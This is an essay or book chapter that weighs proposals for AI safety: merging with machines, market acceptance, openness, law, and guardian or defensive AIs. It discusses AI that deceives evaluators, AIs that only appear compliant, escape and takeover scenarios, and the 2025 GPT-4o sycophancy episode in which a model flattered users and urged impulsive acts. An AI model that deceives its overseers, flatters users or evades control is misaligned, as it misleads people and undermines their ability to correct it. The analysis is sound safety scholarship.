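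If the biological part of a merged mind were in charge, a lesser intelligence would be directing a much greater one, and Kurzweil had argued that a greater intelligence always finds a way around a lesser one's measures. He never explained why putting both inside one head would change this. If the machine part has goals of its own, the biological part is in the same position as the engineers who tried to contain strong AI from outside. If it reliably does what the biological part wants, somebody has already worked out how to build a superintelligence that serves people, and it should be safe outside the head as well. Kurzweil also noted that electronic circuits were already more than a million times faster than the brain's, so the biological part could check only a tiny fraction of the machine part's decisions.

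Kurzweil could reply that the machine part wouldn't need supervision, because engineers would copy its design from the human brain and its values would come with it. This reply depends on engineers reverse engineering the brain. In his dialogue with More, Kurzweil said that copying the brain was not the only way to reach strong AI. The companies that lead AI development in 2026 instead train their systems on enormous quantities of text and other data, without first working out how each region of the brain functions.

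A faithful copy of a human brain would have human faults too. Kurzweil wrote that the Singularity would "amplify the ability to act on our destructive inclinations". Values might also change as a mind grows. Kurzweil quotes Vinge on a mind that keeps growing for thousands of years and then looks back: "what fellow feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" Vinge thought the later mind would be everything the original was and vastly more, but it might still care about very different things.

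Kurzweil called the period in which biological and machine intelligence work together "transbiological". He expected it to be relatively brief and to give way ultimately to a "postbiological" era, about which he wrote only that "it is to be hoped that our values will remain influential". He had been equally cautious with More. He preferred "post biological" to "post human" because he thought the intelligence after the Singularity could still be human and have our better values, but he added, "At least that is what we need to strive for." So even if merger works as he described, it protects people only for a limited time.

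Anyone who chose not to merge would face a separate superintelligence from the beginning. Kurzweil predicted that it would seem like a devoted servant to such people, and that granting their wishes would take up a trivial part of its intellectual power. In the imaginary conversation, Molly worries that she will be a "revered pet", or that the machines will want the matter and energy she uses. The character Ray assures her that preserving the biosphere would take few resources, since it contains less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. He compares this to efforts to preserve the rain forest, as Molly feared he would. Her worry is reasonable, because a superintelligence that needs few resources to keep people alive has less reason to get rid of them, but still needs a reason to look after them.

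### Which people, and would they still be people?

Hibbard replied to "it will be us" by asking "But which of us?" He expected the wealthy and powerful to merge first, and everyone else later "if they allow it". He pointed out that people also build and control nuclear weapons, so the same argument would imply that nuclear weapons reflect our values and need no regulation. He predicted that unregulated AI would create a larger intelligence gap between some people and others than now exists between people and their pets, while everyone kept their competitive instincts. He thought the public should have a choice about this before it happened.

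Kurzweil's general answer to worries about inequality was that new technologies start out expensive and unreliable, then become cheap and good. In 2005 he put the delay between early and late adoption at about a decade, and expected it to shrink to a couple of years by the mid-2020s. A shorter delay would help, but if the machine part of a merged person doubles every year, someone who merges two years earlier has four times as much of it. Someone who buys the same upgrades two years late never catches up. With a ten-year delay, the difference is about a thousandfold. Falling prices also don't help people whom the early adopters decide to exclude.

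Hibbard's question is also a problem for the defense-first position, because a merged person with a large head start and bad intentions would be far more intelligent than the defenders. In 2000, Joy had quoted Hans Moravec on how dangerous a human could be "once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot". Merger could therefore remove the division between people and machines and still leave most people without a defense.

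Joy doubted that anyone could survive as a human being after the most extreme form of merger, in which people download their minds into machines. He thought that life as a robot would probably not resemble human life "in any sense that we understand", and he rejected the idea that such robots would be our children. He gave little argument for these judgments.

Joy had put Kurzweil's scenario to his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, who answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Kurzweil likewise expected many small steps, each winning acceptance as in vitro fertilization had after an initial controversy. Both men may be right about how people would react, but people can get used to a loss as well as an improvement. Joy had also warned in the same essay that a series of small, sensible advances can add up to great danger.

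For safety, whether the downloaded person is still the same person matters less than whether the resulting mind treats others well, since it could be a different person and still be kind. Joy's doubt is relevant because Kurzweil's only reason for expecting the machine to behave well was that it would be human. If it no longer resembles a human in any way we understand, that reason doesn't apply.

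### Whether merger could come in time

Merging with machines can't protect people from an AI that arrives first. Kurzweil's schedule has this problem, since he told More that the period of "increasing intimacy" between biological and nonbiological intelligence would come "subsequent to the achievement of strong AI". He expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. He dated the Singularity to around 2045.

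The gap might not matter if AI improved slowly after reaching human level. Kurzweil told More that passing the test would not transform human identity at once, because other technologies would need longer to mature. But in a hard takeoff of hours or weeks, even a one-year gap would be too long.

There are also reasons to expect merger to fall further behind. Kurzweil complained in 2005 that new medical technologies in the United States waited five to ten years for approval. Brain implants would need that approval, but a program in a data center would not. If machine intelligence doubles every year, separate AI would become between 32 and about a thousand times more powerful during the delay. Max More had warned Kurzweil that organizations and cultures take a long time to adopt new technology. He was arguing that the Singularity would come later, but slow adoption would probably delay merger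 much more than AI itself, because millions of people would have to consent to merger, while a developer could build a separate AI without their consent.

Nick Bostrom doubted that brain–computer interfaces would make healthy people much more intelligent. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he pointed to surgical risks such as infection and bleeding, and argued that people could get most of the same benefits from devices outside the body. The eye already sends the brain around ten million bits of information a second. People are limited by how fast the brain can make sense of information, so a faster connection would do little good unless engineers also upgraded most of the brain. Bostrom remarked that a prosthesis for the whole brain would amount to a general artificial intelligence.

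Kurzweil's nanobots would avoid the surgery, and he thought people could order them to leave. They would also do some of the thinking, which addresses Bostrom's point about the brain's limits. But if people can build machinery that thinks better than a brain, they can presumably run it first in a data center, where it doesn't have to fit into capillaries. As the machine part of a merged mind becomes more powerful, its makers have less need for the biological part.

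The nanobots would also give an attacker a new way to reach people. When Ray says that leaving a virtual world will be like hanging up a telephone, Molly replies, "Assuming you still have control over the software," and Ray agrees that this is a concern. Kurzweil expected that governments would occasionally have a legitimate need to monitor the software running in people's brains. Today a hostile AI would have to persuade an engineer to switch off a safeguard, but with access to his nanobots it might be able to change what he sees and feels.

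Merger looks most promising if it happens slowly and includes nearly everyone. People could then try a small upgrade and reverse it if something went wrong, before taking the next step. No small group would have a decisive lead, and anyone who became dangerous would be surrounded by others of similar ability. Merging slowly and broadly is the best reply to Hibbard, and it partly addresses the worry that a merged mind's values might change.

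Merging at a safe pace needs more time than Kurzweil's figures allow, since the biological share in the example falls from a half to a thousandth in ten years. It also depends on people recognizing mistakes, but someone whose values have shifted a little with each upgrade will judge the latest one by the shifted values and may see nothing to correct. And while billions of people merge slowly, somebody has to keep laboratories from quickly building a separate superintelligence. That would be a form of relinquishment that is difficult to enforce, so a safe merger would need some of the restraint it was supposed to make unnecessary.

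### Merger in 2026

In published trials, researchers have mostly used brain implants to try to restore abilities that patients have lost. Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, placed 256 electrodes in the brain of a man whose speech had become very hard to understand because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Their system turned his attempts to speak into text at about 32 words a minute, with more than 97 percent of the words correct. Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues (2025), in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis*, turned brain signals from attempted speech into a synthetic voice almost without delay, though listeners could correctly write down only a little over half of the words.

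These are remarkable results for someone who has lost his speech, but ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. The implants put into words what the person has already thought. They don't add the memory or reasoning that Kurzweil's merger requires.

Some people in the industry nevertheless hope that people will merge with AI. In 2019, Elon Musk described the long-term aim of his implant company, Neuralink, as a kind of symbiosis with AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that merging was probably the best outcome people could hope for. He later helped found Merge Labs, a brain–computer interface company.

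Kurzweil returned to the subject in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*. According to Business Standard's review, *Robots in your veins*, he expects AI to be better than all humans at "every skill possessed by any human" by 2029. He still thinks nanobots will enter the brain through the capillaries during the 2030s and connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud. A Cato Institute review quotes his hope that this will allow more abstract thought than the brain can support on its own. According to the summary on Penguin's page for the book, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s, and people will connect their brains directly to it by 2045.

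The two accounts date the first connections differently, but in both, AI passes human ability before people merge with it. In 2026 people already use AI through screens, keyboards and microphones, and its developers can improve it without waiting for progress on implants.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, as quoted in Publishers Weekly's review, Kurzweil writes that people will build the interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". This makes the timing problem worse, because merger then depends on a separate superhuman AI to help redesign people's brains. People would need a good reason other than merger to trust that AI before the work began.

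## An open society and free market as the source of machine values

Kurzweil gave another reason for trusting machines, which would apply even to a machine that nobody had merged with. In *The Singularity Is Near* he recommended an "open free-market system" in which technology advances by small steps, each "subject to market acceptance". He thought this would give technology the best chance of embodying widespread human values. He stated this argument, which he called subtle, in a single sentence, and most of the detail comes from his other remarks and from writers who shared his outlook.

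### How a market could give machines good values

Kurzweil relied partly on customers to give AI good values. If a company's AI lies to people or loses their money, they will go to a competitor, so developers have a reason to improve the machines people like and drop the others. After many rounds of this, AI might suit its users much as dogs came to suit their owners because people kept breeding the friendly ones. The idea is attractive because nobody would have to define good behavior, which philosophers have never agreed on how to do.

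He also expected strong AI to emerge "from many diverse efforts", in which case no single developer's mistake or ideology would decide the outcome. He favored decentralized technology in general, noting that when one hub of the internet fails, information takes another route.

Kurzweil also thought openness was safer than secrecy. He predicted that "secretive government programs", along with the underground development he considered inevitable, would create an unstable environment in which dangerous uses would probably dominate. As evidence, he again cited the response to computer viruses, which he credited to responsible programmers having wide access to the necessary knowledge.

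Market acceptance works well for toasters because an owner whose toaster burns the bread notices, bears the loss himself and buys a different brand. It worked badly for leaded gasoline. Drivers bought it for decades because it stopped their engines from knocking, but everyone nearby breathed the lead. Few parents could connect the lead with a child's trouble at school, and later reforms could not reverse the damage to that child's brain.

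Customers can filter out bad products if they can see the fault, the harm falls on them, and somebody can undo the mistake. Having many developers helps only if the rest of society survives when one of them fails, and openness helps only if critics can recognize a flaw and have time to fix it.

### The case for openness

The futurist Jamais Cascio (2004) argued for openness in much more detail in *Open the Future*. In April 2000 he had debated Joy, who called for a top-down international regime to control AI and nanotechnology. Cascio replied that such control only drives development into the hands of secretive agencies, political movements and corporations. His examples included the US National Security Agency and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway.

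Cascio wanted developers to publish how their technologies work, so that millions of people could look for errors. He pointed to open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and claimed that its volunteers made programs harder to attack than company programmers did. He admitted that terrorists would read the published material too. But he argued that they would get the technology anyway, and that openness would produce far more people who understood the danger and wanted to help.

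Cascio gave an example from biological defense. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency was upgrading its air-quality monitors to detect certain germs that terrorists might release. Analyzing the samples took so much computing power that it limited the number of monitors and the variety of germs they could detect. Cascio proposed sending the data to millions of home computers. If the computers found a threat, any biologist with time to spare could download the results and start work on a countermeasure.

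This is a good plan against a germ, but a hostile AI with an internet connection could read everything the biologists publish. Human terrorists could too, but Cascio expected the defenders to vastly outnumber them. The defenders might not outnumber an AI that can run many copies of itself.

An AI is also harder to inspect than an ordinary program. A programmer can read source code line by line and find the instruction that causes a fault. The behavior of a present-day AI model comes mostly from billions of numbers that its developers set through training, and researchers can interpret only a small part of them. Publishing the numbers lets outsiders experiment with the model, but they may still not learn what it would do in a situation they haven't tried.

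Cascio's openness also conflicts with Kurzweil's free market. Cascio complained that companies care about market share, liability and trade secrets, and he wanted weaker intellectual property laws and public ownership of publicly funded research. But a company that leads the AI market has a reason to keep its methods secret. Cascio also argued that bans would fail because no nation would risk a "singularity gap" with its rivals, whatever treaties it had signed. A government that fears falling behind is also unlikely to publish its best work.

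Some people who worried about superintelligence drew the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In *Superintelligence*, a review of several writers, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) read Yudkowsky as suggesting that a small elite group might do best to develop advanced AI in secret, and criticized this view as elitist. A small secret group also gives up the outside criticism that Cascio valued, so the outcome depends entirely on the group's own competence and good intentions.

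### Faults that customers can't see or undo

A deceptive AI behaves well while people are judging it and pursues something else when they aren't. Customers can't reject it for a fault they don't know about, and their choices may favor AIs that deceive more skillfully. Suppose two AI bookkeepers steal from their clients, one clumsily and the other skillfully. The clients catch the clumsy one and cancel their contracts. The skillful one stays on the market with an excellent reputation, and its developer uses it as the basis for the next version.

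An AI can also do harm without deceiving its owner. If it helps him manipulate an election or drive a competitor out of business by fraud, he may be happy with it, and the people it harms can't return it because they didn't buy it.

Fast improvement removes the chance to correct mistakes. Market acceptance takes time, because people have to use a product, notice what is wrong with it and tell others. In a hard takeoff, the AI could pass through many versions before customers had judged the first. Kurzweil recommended the market even though it depends on recovering from errors. Just before doing so, he wrote that people cannot recall a self-improving strong AI, and he quoted Yudkowsky's requirement that its initial design have "zero nonrecoverable errors".

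Having many suppliers usually protects people because the others can keep working when one fails, as when one of a city's bakeries burns down. But if a single failure could be fatal to everyone, each additional AI developer also adds risk. Suppose each developer has a one percent chance of building an AI that escapes control and can't be stopped. With one developer, the risk is one percent. With a hundred developers whose chances are independent, the risk that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

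The market may still be a way to improve AI that is honest and changes slowly. Kurzweil may have had that kind of AI in mind, since he expected AI to advance in many small steps. But he also wanted the market to help with "pathological" strong AI, where these conditions are least likely to hold.

### The flattering chatbot of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally tested how well customers' approval works as a filter. It released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

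OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

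Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The users seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests of its behavior generally looked good too. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to check this. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

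OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported growing concern by then among AI experts, former executives and users.

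OpenAI had used users' approval as a training signal, as a test result and as the reason for launching, and it misled the company each time. People often enjoy flattery, so they can approve of an answer that is bad for them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer, but that person may take weeks to discover that the advice was poor. Customers' immediate approval can therefore reward behavior that works against them, which is a problem for Kurzweil's argument even if the machine is neither deceptive nor hostile.

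Correction after release went much better. Users complained in public, OpenAI listened, and most of the problem was gone in less than a week. That partly supports both Kurzweil and Cascio, since developers working in secret would not have heard from so many critics. But the conditions were unusually good. The flattery was conspicuous, the old version was still available, and the model did nothing to prevent its replacement. Even so, OpenAI could not take back advice people had already followed.

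The episode also shows how concentrated a market can become. OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so one company's misjudgment could affect more people than live in the European Union. The many diverse efforts Kurzweil describes offer less protection when so many customers choose the same product.

OpenAI changed its procedures in response, promising to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when users liked the model in tests.

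### Nuclear weapons and the 1918 flu

Hibbard also used his comparison with nuclear weapons against the market argument. He wrote that Kurzweil surely couldn't believe an open market would have been better than the secretive government programs that controlled those weapons. A buyer who is satisfied with an atomic bomb is a danger to everyone else, and the first mistake could destroy a city.

Kurzweil could answer that a secret government program built the bomb, and that AI has many peaceful uses whereas few customers have a peaceful use for a warhead. Both replies are fair, but neither shows that a market would keep the dangerous versions of AI away from people who would misuse them. The peaceful uses might make that harder, because they give companies a reason to sell the technology widely.

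Hibbard's other example came from Kurzweil's recent writing. In October 2005, scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed some 50 million people, and the US government put its complete genome in a public database. On October 9, Kurzweil demanded immediate steps to remove it, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005). Eight days later, he made the case in the *New York Times* with Bill Joy, his opponent in 2000. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the publication "extremely foolish" and compared the genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They thought the genome was even more dangerous than plans for an atomic bomb, because a virus requires no rare materials and could kill many more people.

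Supporters of publication had argued, much as Cascio did, that the data would help scientists everywhere prepare for future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy replied that researchers could publish particular insights, such as the role of a key mutation, without publishing the complete genome. They suggested sharing it only with scientists who gave suitable security assurances, and called for international agreements among scientific organizations to limit such publications.

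Hibbard concluded that for viruses Kurzweil and Joy "prefer secretive government programs", which goes beyond what they wrote. They wanted scientific societies and industry to help decide what to publish, and restricting access to one genome is different from putting all research under government control. They did ask for a new "Manhattan Project" to develop defenses against viruses, but they were probably referring to the original project's scale and urgency, not its secrecy.

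Hibbard was still right about the main point. Kurzweil accepted that some knowledge helps attackers more than defenders and that openness about it is a mistake. If he called the flu genome a case of fine-grained relinquishment, which he had always allowed, he would have to explain which knowledge about AI deserves the same treatment, and he never did. He took unfriendly AI too seriously to simply assume that none does.

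Kurzweil's choice between an open market and secret programs also left out Hibbard's proposal, which was public regulation of AI under rules that democratic countries agree on collectively and try to extend to other countries. A regulator can consider the harm to people who didn't buy the product, which customers have little reason to do. Kurzweil accepted safety regulation for technology in general, but Hibbard noted that Kurzweil's reply to critics on regulation discussed only whether it would slow progress. Regulation doesn't remove every difficulty, since a deceptive AI might fool the inspectors too, but it addresses a danger that the market doesn't.

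### What happens when people are no longer useful

Market acceptance might fail even if every product is honest and does what its buyer wants. In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom argued that competition could gradually eliminate the things people value. Future minds that spent part of their resources on leisure, art, friendship and other activities that make life worthwhile would compete with minds that put everything into growing and copying themselves. If nothing restrained the competition, the second kind would eventually own nearly everything.

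A small disadvantage in growth is enough to let a competitor dominate the market. Suppose two businesses start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by ten percent a year, while the other gives its members longer holidays and grows by eight. After a century, the more generous business has about 14 percent of their combined wealth, and after three centuries it has less than half a percent, even though nobody has attacked it and it is much richer than when it began.

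Bostrom noted that evolution had produced humor, music and love, perhaps partly because they helped people impress one another, but he saw no guarantee that they would remain useful. In his bleakest scenario, competing minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized modules until no conscious being is left to enjoy the resulting wealth. He thought that only a *singleton*, a single decision-making authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, could reliably control this process in the long run. His position was therefore close to the central control, with its risk of tyranny, that Kurzweil and Cascio most wanted to avoid.

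The argument is speculative, since a society might tax the most ruthless competitors or grow so rich that the disadvantage does not matter. But it weakens Kurzweil's assumption that a free market will preserve the values of those who started it, because nobody chooses the combined result of customers' choices among products.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, described a nearer danger that doesn't require a hard takeoff or an AI that plots against people. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and create culture. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less need to keep people satisfied.

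Customers' influence through market acceptance depends on having money to spend, which most of them get from wages. If AI does their jobs better and more cheaply, their wages fall, and companies earn more by serving whoever still has money. Customers can still reject a product, but companies lose less when they do. People might ask the government for help, but a government that gets its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues argued that losses of influence in one area could speed up losses in the others, until people could no longer reverse the process.

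Each step could pass Kurzweil's test. A company replaces one department with AI because its customers like the lower prices, and its competitors follow because they have to. Releasing AI in small steps doesn't help here, because every step looks like an improvement to the people who approve it.

### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson offered a better defense of an open society by giving up the claim that machines will absorb its values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asked readers to imagine being forced to move to another country. Most would look for good products, low prices and little danger of robbery or murder, rather than study how its people answer surveys about their values. Hanson thought people should judge future robots the same way. If robots obey a law that both sides accept, and get what they want through voluntary trade, what they want doesn't matter much.

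He argued that this would remain true when robots became vastly more capable than people. Humans would then be like pensioners choosing a country to retire in. They would have few skills to offer, but they could live comfortably on their property if the robots respected it. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson pointed out that most horses could not earn their keep after cars replaced them. People have an advantage over horses because they can own things. With secure property rights, he thought, even modest savings could support many descendants.

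Hanson wanted people and robots to live together and use the same courts and contracts, so that robots would have their own reasons to keep those institutions strong. He did not claim that robots would be harmless, but he regarded differences in values as a distraction, since trade and treaties already keep the peace between nations that disagree about many things.

He said less about why powerful machines would go on obeying the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a forum post, argues that law works because a large majority commits to defending anyone who is attacked, so even a strong attacker faces a stronger coalition. A group of robots that wanted to rob humanity would have to recruit a majority in secret, and each robot it approached would have reason to report the plot. Robots that joined would also have to worry that the majority, having robbed one weak group, might later rob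 them.

This argument doesn't require the machines to like people, so it is much stronger than Kurzweil's hope that they will become tolerant by developing in a tolerant society. But it does require a balance of power. As the post acknowledges, an agent stronger than all the others combined has nothing to fear from the law. A hard takeoff could produce such an agent.

The post identifies a clear line between humans and machines as another weakness. If every robot expects the others to treat humans as a special case, robbing humans wouldn't make other robots feel threatened. The post therefore recommends a great variety of robots and of combinations of robots and people, so that nobody can say exactly where the line is. Merger might help more by blurring this line than by creating the shared values Kurzweil expected from it. However, a line can be obvious even when some cases are hard to classify,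 and the line between those who do useful work and those who only own property might be one.

Machines also may not need law as people do. The summary of a University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), observes that rules help people partly because people have limited memories, show favoritism and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those limits have less reason to value the rule of law. If robots could coordinate easily, they could also conspire more easily, and the difficulty of conspiring was one of the main protections in the argument above.

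The strongest version of the decentralized approach that deals directly with AI safety comes from the Foresight Institute. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) described civilization as an existing superintelligence, far more capable than any individual, to which both people and machines contribute. Civilization has no overall goal, but most of its activity consists of voluntary exchanges, which people enter because they expect to benefit. The paper therefore favored strengthening this system over designing a machine with perfect goals. It compared the search for such a machine to the old search for a perfect king, which political thinkers gave up when they learned to divide power.

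Their model was the US Constitution, whose framers wanted to prevent tyranny rather than produce an ideal government. Applied to AI, this means many systems should serve many owners, with checks and balances to keep any one of them from dominating. This aim is more modest than giving a machine human values, and people have some experience with it.

Peterson and colleagues acknowledged that machines could not enforce agreed rules on one another unless their computers were secure, and that most computers are not. Engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but companies have rarely adopted them. Small firms rely on attackers choosing larger targets, and large firms manage their weaknesses instead of removing them. According to the authors, a security mechanism that costs even three percent more is very unlikely to spread. This is a problem for an argument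 based on voluntary exchange, because companies have had decades to choose safer products and mostly have not.

They also conceded, years before *Gradual Disempowerment*, that civilization serves people only while they have skills or capital to offer. Once machines can do everything better, people have only capital to offer, and many have none. To address this, they proposed Drexler's idea of an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Trustees would hold most of it at first and release it gradually, so that people didn't lose everything through early mistakes. This would answer the worry about wages if the shares were valuable and the machines respected them. The proposal therefore still depends on Hanson's condition that somebody must be able to enforce the property rights of people who are no longer needed.

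A hard takeoff is the greatest difficulty for the plan, and Peterson and colleagues agreed with Bostrom that it was more likely than a slow one. They answered that if people can give the first superintelligent machine the right goal, they can also stop it from taking over and distribute its abilities among many "non-coercive entities". That may be easier than describing everything humans value. But the developers would still have to know how to build a superintelligent machine that refrains from coercion, and they can't learn that from customers or competitors.

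## Trusted machines as guards against hostile ones

Kurzweil had argued that a defense must be more intelligent than the threat, and that people can't meet this condition against strong AI. Another machine might meet it. If people gave the job of defense to an AI as capable as any attacker, Kurzweil's premise would no longer be an objection to a technological immune system, but they would have to trust the AI defending them.

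### Machines that design the shield

Plans to defend against nanotechnology depended on AI from the start. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) called his proposed immune system an *active shield* to distinguish it from a fixed wall. He expected dangerous replicators to arrive before the shield because they are much simpler to design, as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The first group to build replicating machines, which he called the "leading force", would have to contain them while it worked on protection.

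One of Drexler's containment devices was a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, with a work space no wider than a human hair. If anyone tried to open it, or anything inside started to get out, sensors would set off a charge that destroyed the contents. He wanted engineers, biologists, hobbyists and automated design systems to hold contests between replicators and shields in sealed laboratories of various sizes. Promising shields would go on to tests in Earthlike environments in space.

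AI would give the defenders most of their advantage. Drexler imagined automated engineering systems that work a million times faster than human engineers. If the leading force could use them for a year, its shield would contain a million years of engineering, and he thought this might be enough to stop every physically possible threat. By the same figures, a rival who started one day later would be about 2,700 years of engineering behind. The plan therefore works only if the people who want a shield get the machines first.

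Drexler thought such machines could be trustworthy, "at least by human standards". Some parts of an AI could reject the ideas of other parts on ethical grounds, as a conscience does. If engineers gave the parts different designs, one part could catch another's errors. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person would also have more time to reconsider. He also pointed out that courts and other institutions already restrain powerful ones, which suggested to him that "AI systems can control AI systems".

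These are good reasons to expect fewer mistakes but weaker reasons to expect good intentions, because a machine with the wrong aims could use its extra time to plan. People would also struggle to inspect the finished shield, since no human engineer could follow a million years of design work. The contests would expose a shield that failed to stop replicators, but might not expose one that stopped them and could also do something its designers had never asked for.

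In Kurzweil's imaginary conversation of 2005, Charles Darwin asks what would happen if a hacker altered the immune system's software. The question is more serious when the immune system is intelligent, because a hostile AI might alter the software, or the defender might do so while improving its own program. Whoever controlled the altered software would have a worldwide force already in place and equipped to destroy things, so every improvement to the defense also increases the damage it could do in the wrong hands.

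As a partial remedy, Drexler proposed building defenses that can do only one thing. He described an automated system in space that would fire only at massive flights of missiles and couldn't tell which side had launched them. No general could use it to attack another country or blockade space. These limits would make the system safe, and nobody would need to trust its judgment on anything except missile attacks.

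Some recent proposals for defensive AI have a similarly narrow purpose. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) calls for a "digital immune system" for the United States. One AI model in the system would learn the normal readings of a power grid and flag unusual voltages before they damaged equipment. Another would compare every order for synthetic DNA with a database of pathogen fragments and halt dangerous ones. Engineers can test such a model on known attacks, and it needs no goals beyond its task. But people decide where to put it and what it should watch, and a superintelligence could look for a route that nobody had thought to watch. Other barriers that people design have the same weakness.

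### Hibbard's complying AIs

Hibbard's complying AIs would have the much broader task of helping to detect and eliminate AIs that violate regulation. He called defenses of this kind very difficult but necessary.

If a laboratory secretly built an AI that broke the rules, the complying AIs would have to notice it, show that it broke the rules, and get it shut down before it became more capable than they were. At first they would have the advantage of working openly on the best computers available, with help from governments and from one another. Drexler had listed similar advantages for any established defense: prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies. In a hard takeoff of a few hours, however, the illegal AI could overtake the guards before inspectors had finished discussing the first report.

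Regulators could save time by letting the guards act without permission, but a guard that misjudged a harmless system could then destroy it before anyone could object. This would be another form of Joy's autoimmune disease. Hibbard wrote only that complying AIs would "help", so he may have wanted people to make the final decision. Requiring human approval is safer if the guards make mistakes but more dangerous if a hostile AI acts quickly. Hibbard did not say how regulators should choose.

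The guards must also follow rules that their opponent ignores. Human police overcome this handicap because they greatly outnumber criminals and have better equipment. Complying AIs would have the same advantage only if law-abiding developers stayed ahead of everyone else, much as Drexler's leading force would have to.

The guards would have to be the kind of machine Hibbard wanted engineers to build, one that does not want to get around protective measures. If the engineers cannot tell an AI that complies from one that only appears to, they may appoint the latter as a guard and give it official permission to eliminate its rivals.

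### One machine in charge of the solar system

Yudkowsky (2001) had considered a far more powerful guard four years earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He used the term *Friendly AI* for an AI that benefits people without harming them, and stays that way however much it improves itself. He described two ways such machines could protect people.

In the first, Friendly AIs of roughly human ability take jobs in ordinary society. An AI working in nanotechnology would help enthusiastically with immune systems but refuse to develop weapons, so defensive research would move ahead of offensive research. This resembles Hibbard's plan without the police powers. Yudkowsky doubted that this would last, because such an AI would become a superintelligence once it ran on a computer built with nanotechnology.

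He called the second the *Sysop Scenario*, after the system operator who runs a computer network. A single Friendly superintelligence would act as the operating system of the solar system, and later of all the space that people occupied. An ordinary operating system stops one program from overwriting another's memory, and the Sysop would similarly stop one person from harming another. In Yudkowsky's example, a man can do anything he likes with the matter he controls, but if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, he gets an "illegal operation" error. Otherwise he might never notice the Sysop.

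Yudkowsky also imagined a transition in which the Friendly AI would develop nanotechnology as fast as possible and offer each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system. They could move their minds into computers, stay on Earth, or take time to decide.

A Sysop would control the materials that an attacker needs, so nobody could build gray goo or a hostile AI, and the Sysop would not have to win an arms race against either. Every other defense in the debate has to detect a threat and respond in time.

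Yudkowsky presented the Sysop scenario as his personal opinion and did not want programmers to build it into an AI. He thought a Friendly AI should choose to become a Sysop only if it predicted good results. If it turned out that no single entity could be trusted with power, he argued, a Friendly AI would favor many independent civilizations. This makes the proposal less dogmatic, but it also lets the machine decide whether it is fit to rule.

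### The ace of spades

Yudkowsky came to prefer one guardian by considering what might happen with many. Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* describes a future in which most people live as software in "polises", computers a few meters across that hold enormous populations. The polises leave one another in peace. Yudkowsky asked why they would, since one aggressor is enough to start a war.

Yudkowsky imagined that each new superintelligence becomes the guardian of its own polis, with its own idea of what is good. Most are benevolent, but a few shut themselves off and do as they please inside. Eventually an aggressor appears. If you keep flipping through a deck of cards, he wrote, "sooner or later you'll turn up the ace of spades". The aggressor destroys everyone in the solar system who is not already living behind another superintelligence's defenses.

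He gave no probabilities, but the deck suggests an example. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 1-in-52 chance of being an aggressor, and the chances are independent. The probability that none of 52 is an aggressor is (51/52)⁵², or about 36 percent, which leaves a 64 percent chance of at least one. With ten superintelligences the chance is about 18 percent, and with two hundred it is about 98 percent. (Someone who turns over all the cards in a real deck is certain to find the ace, but nothing guarantees exactly one aggressor in every 52 machines.)

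The calculation depends on each machine's risk being independent of the others. If 52 developers copy one design, they will probably get 52 safe machines or 52 dangerous ones, and the chance of getting any dangerous machine stays close to 1 in 52. The risk from each new machine may also fall, since developers can learn from earlier mistakes and a benevolent superintelligence could help them with the next design. If it fell fast enough, the total risk would never approach certainty, however many machines people built.

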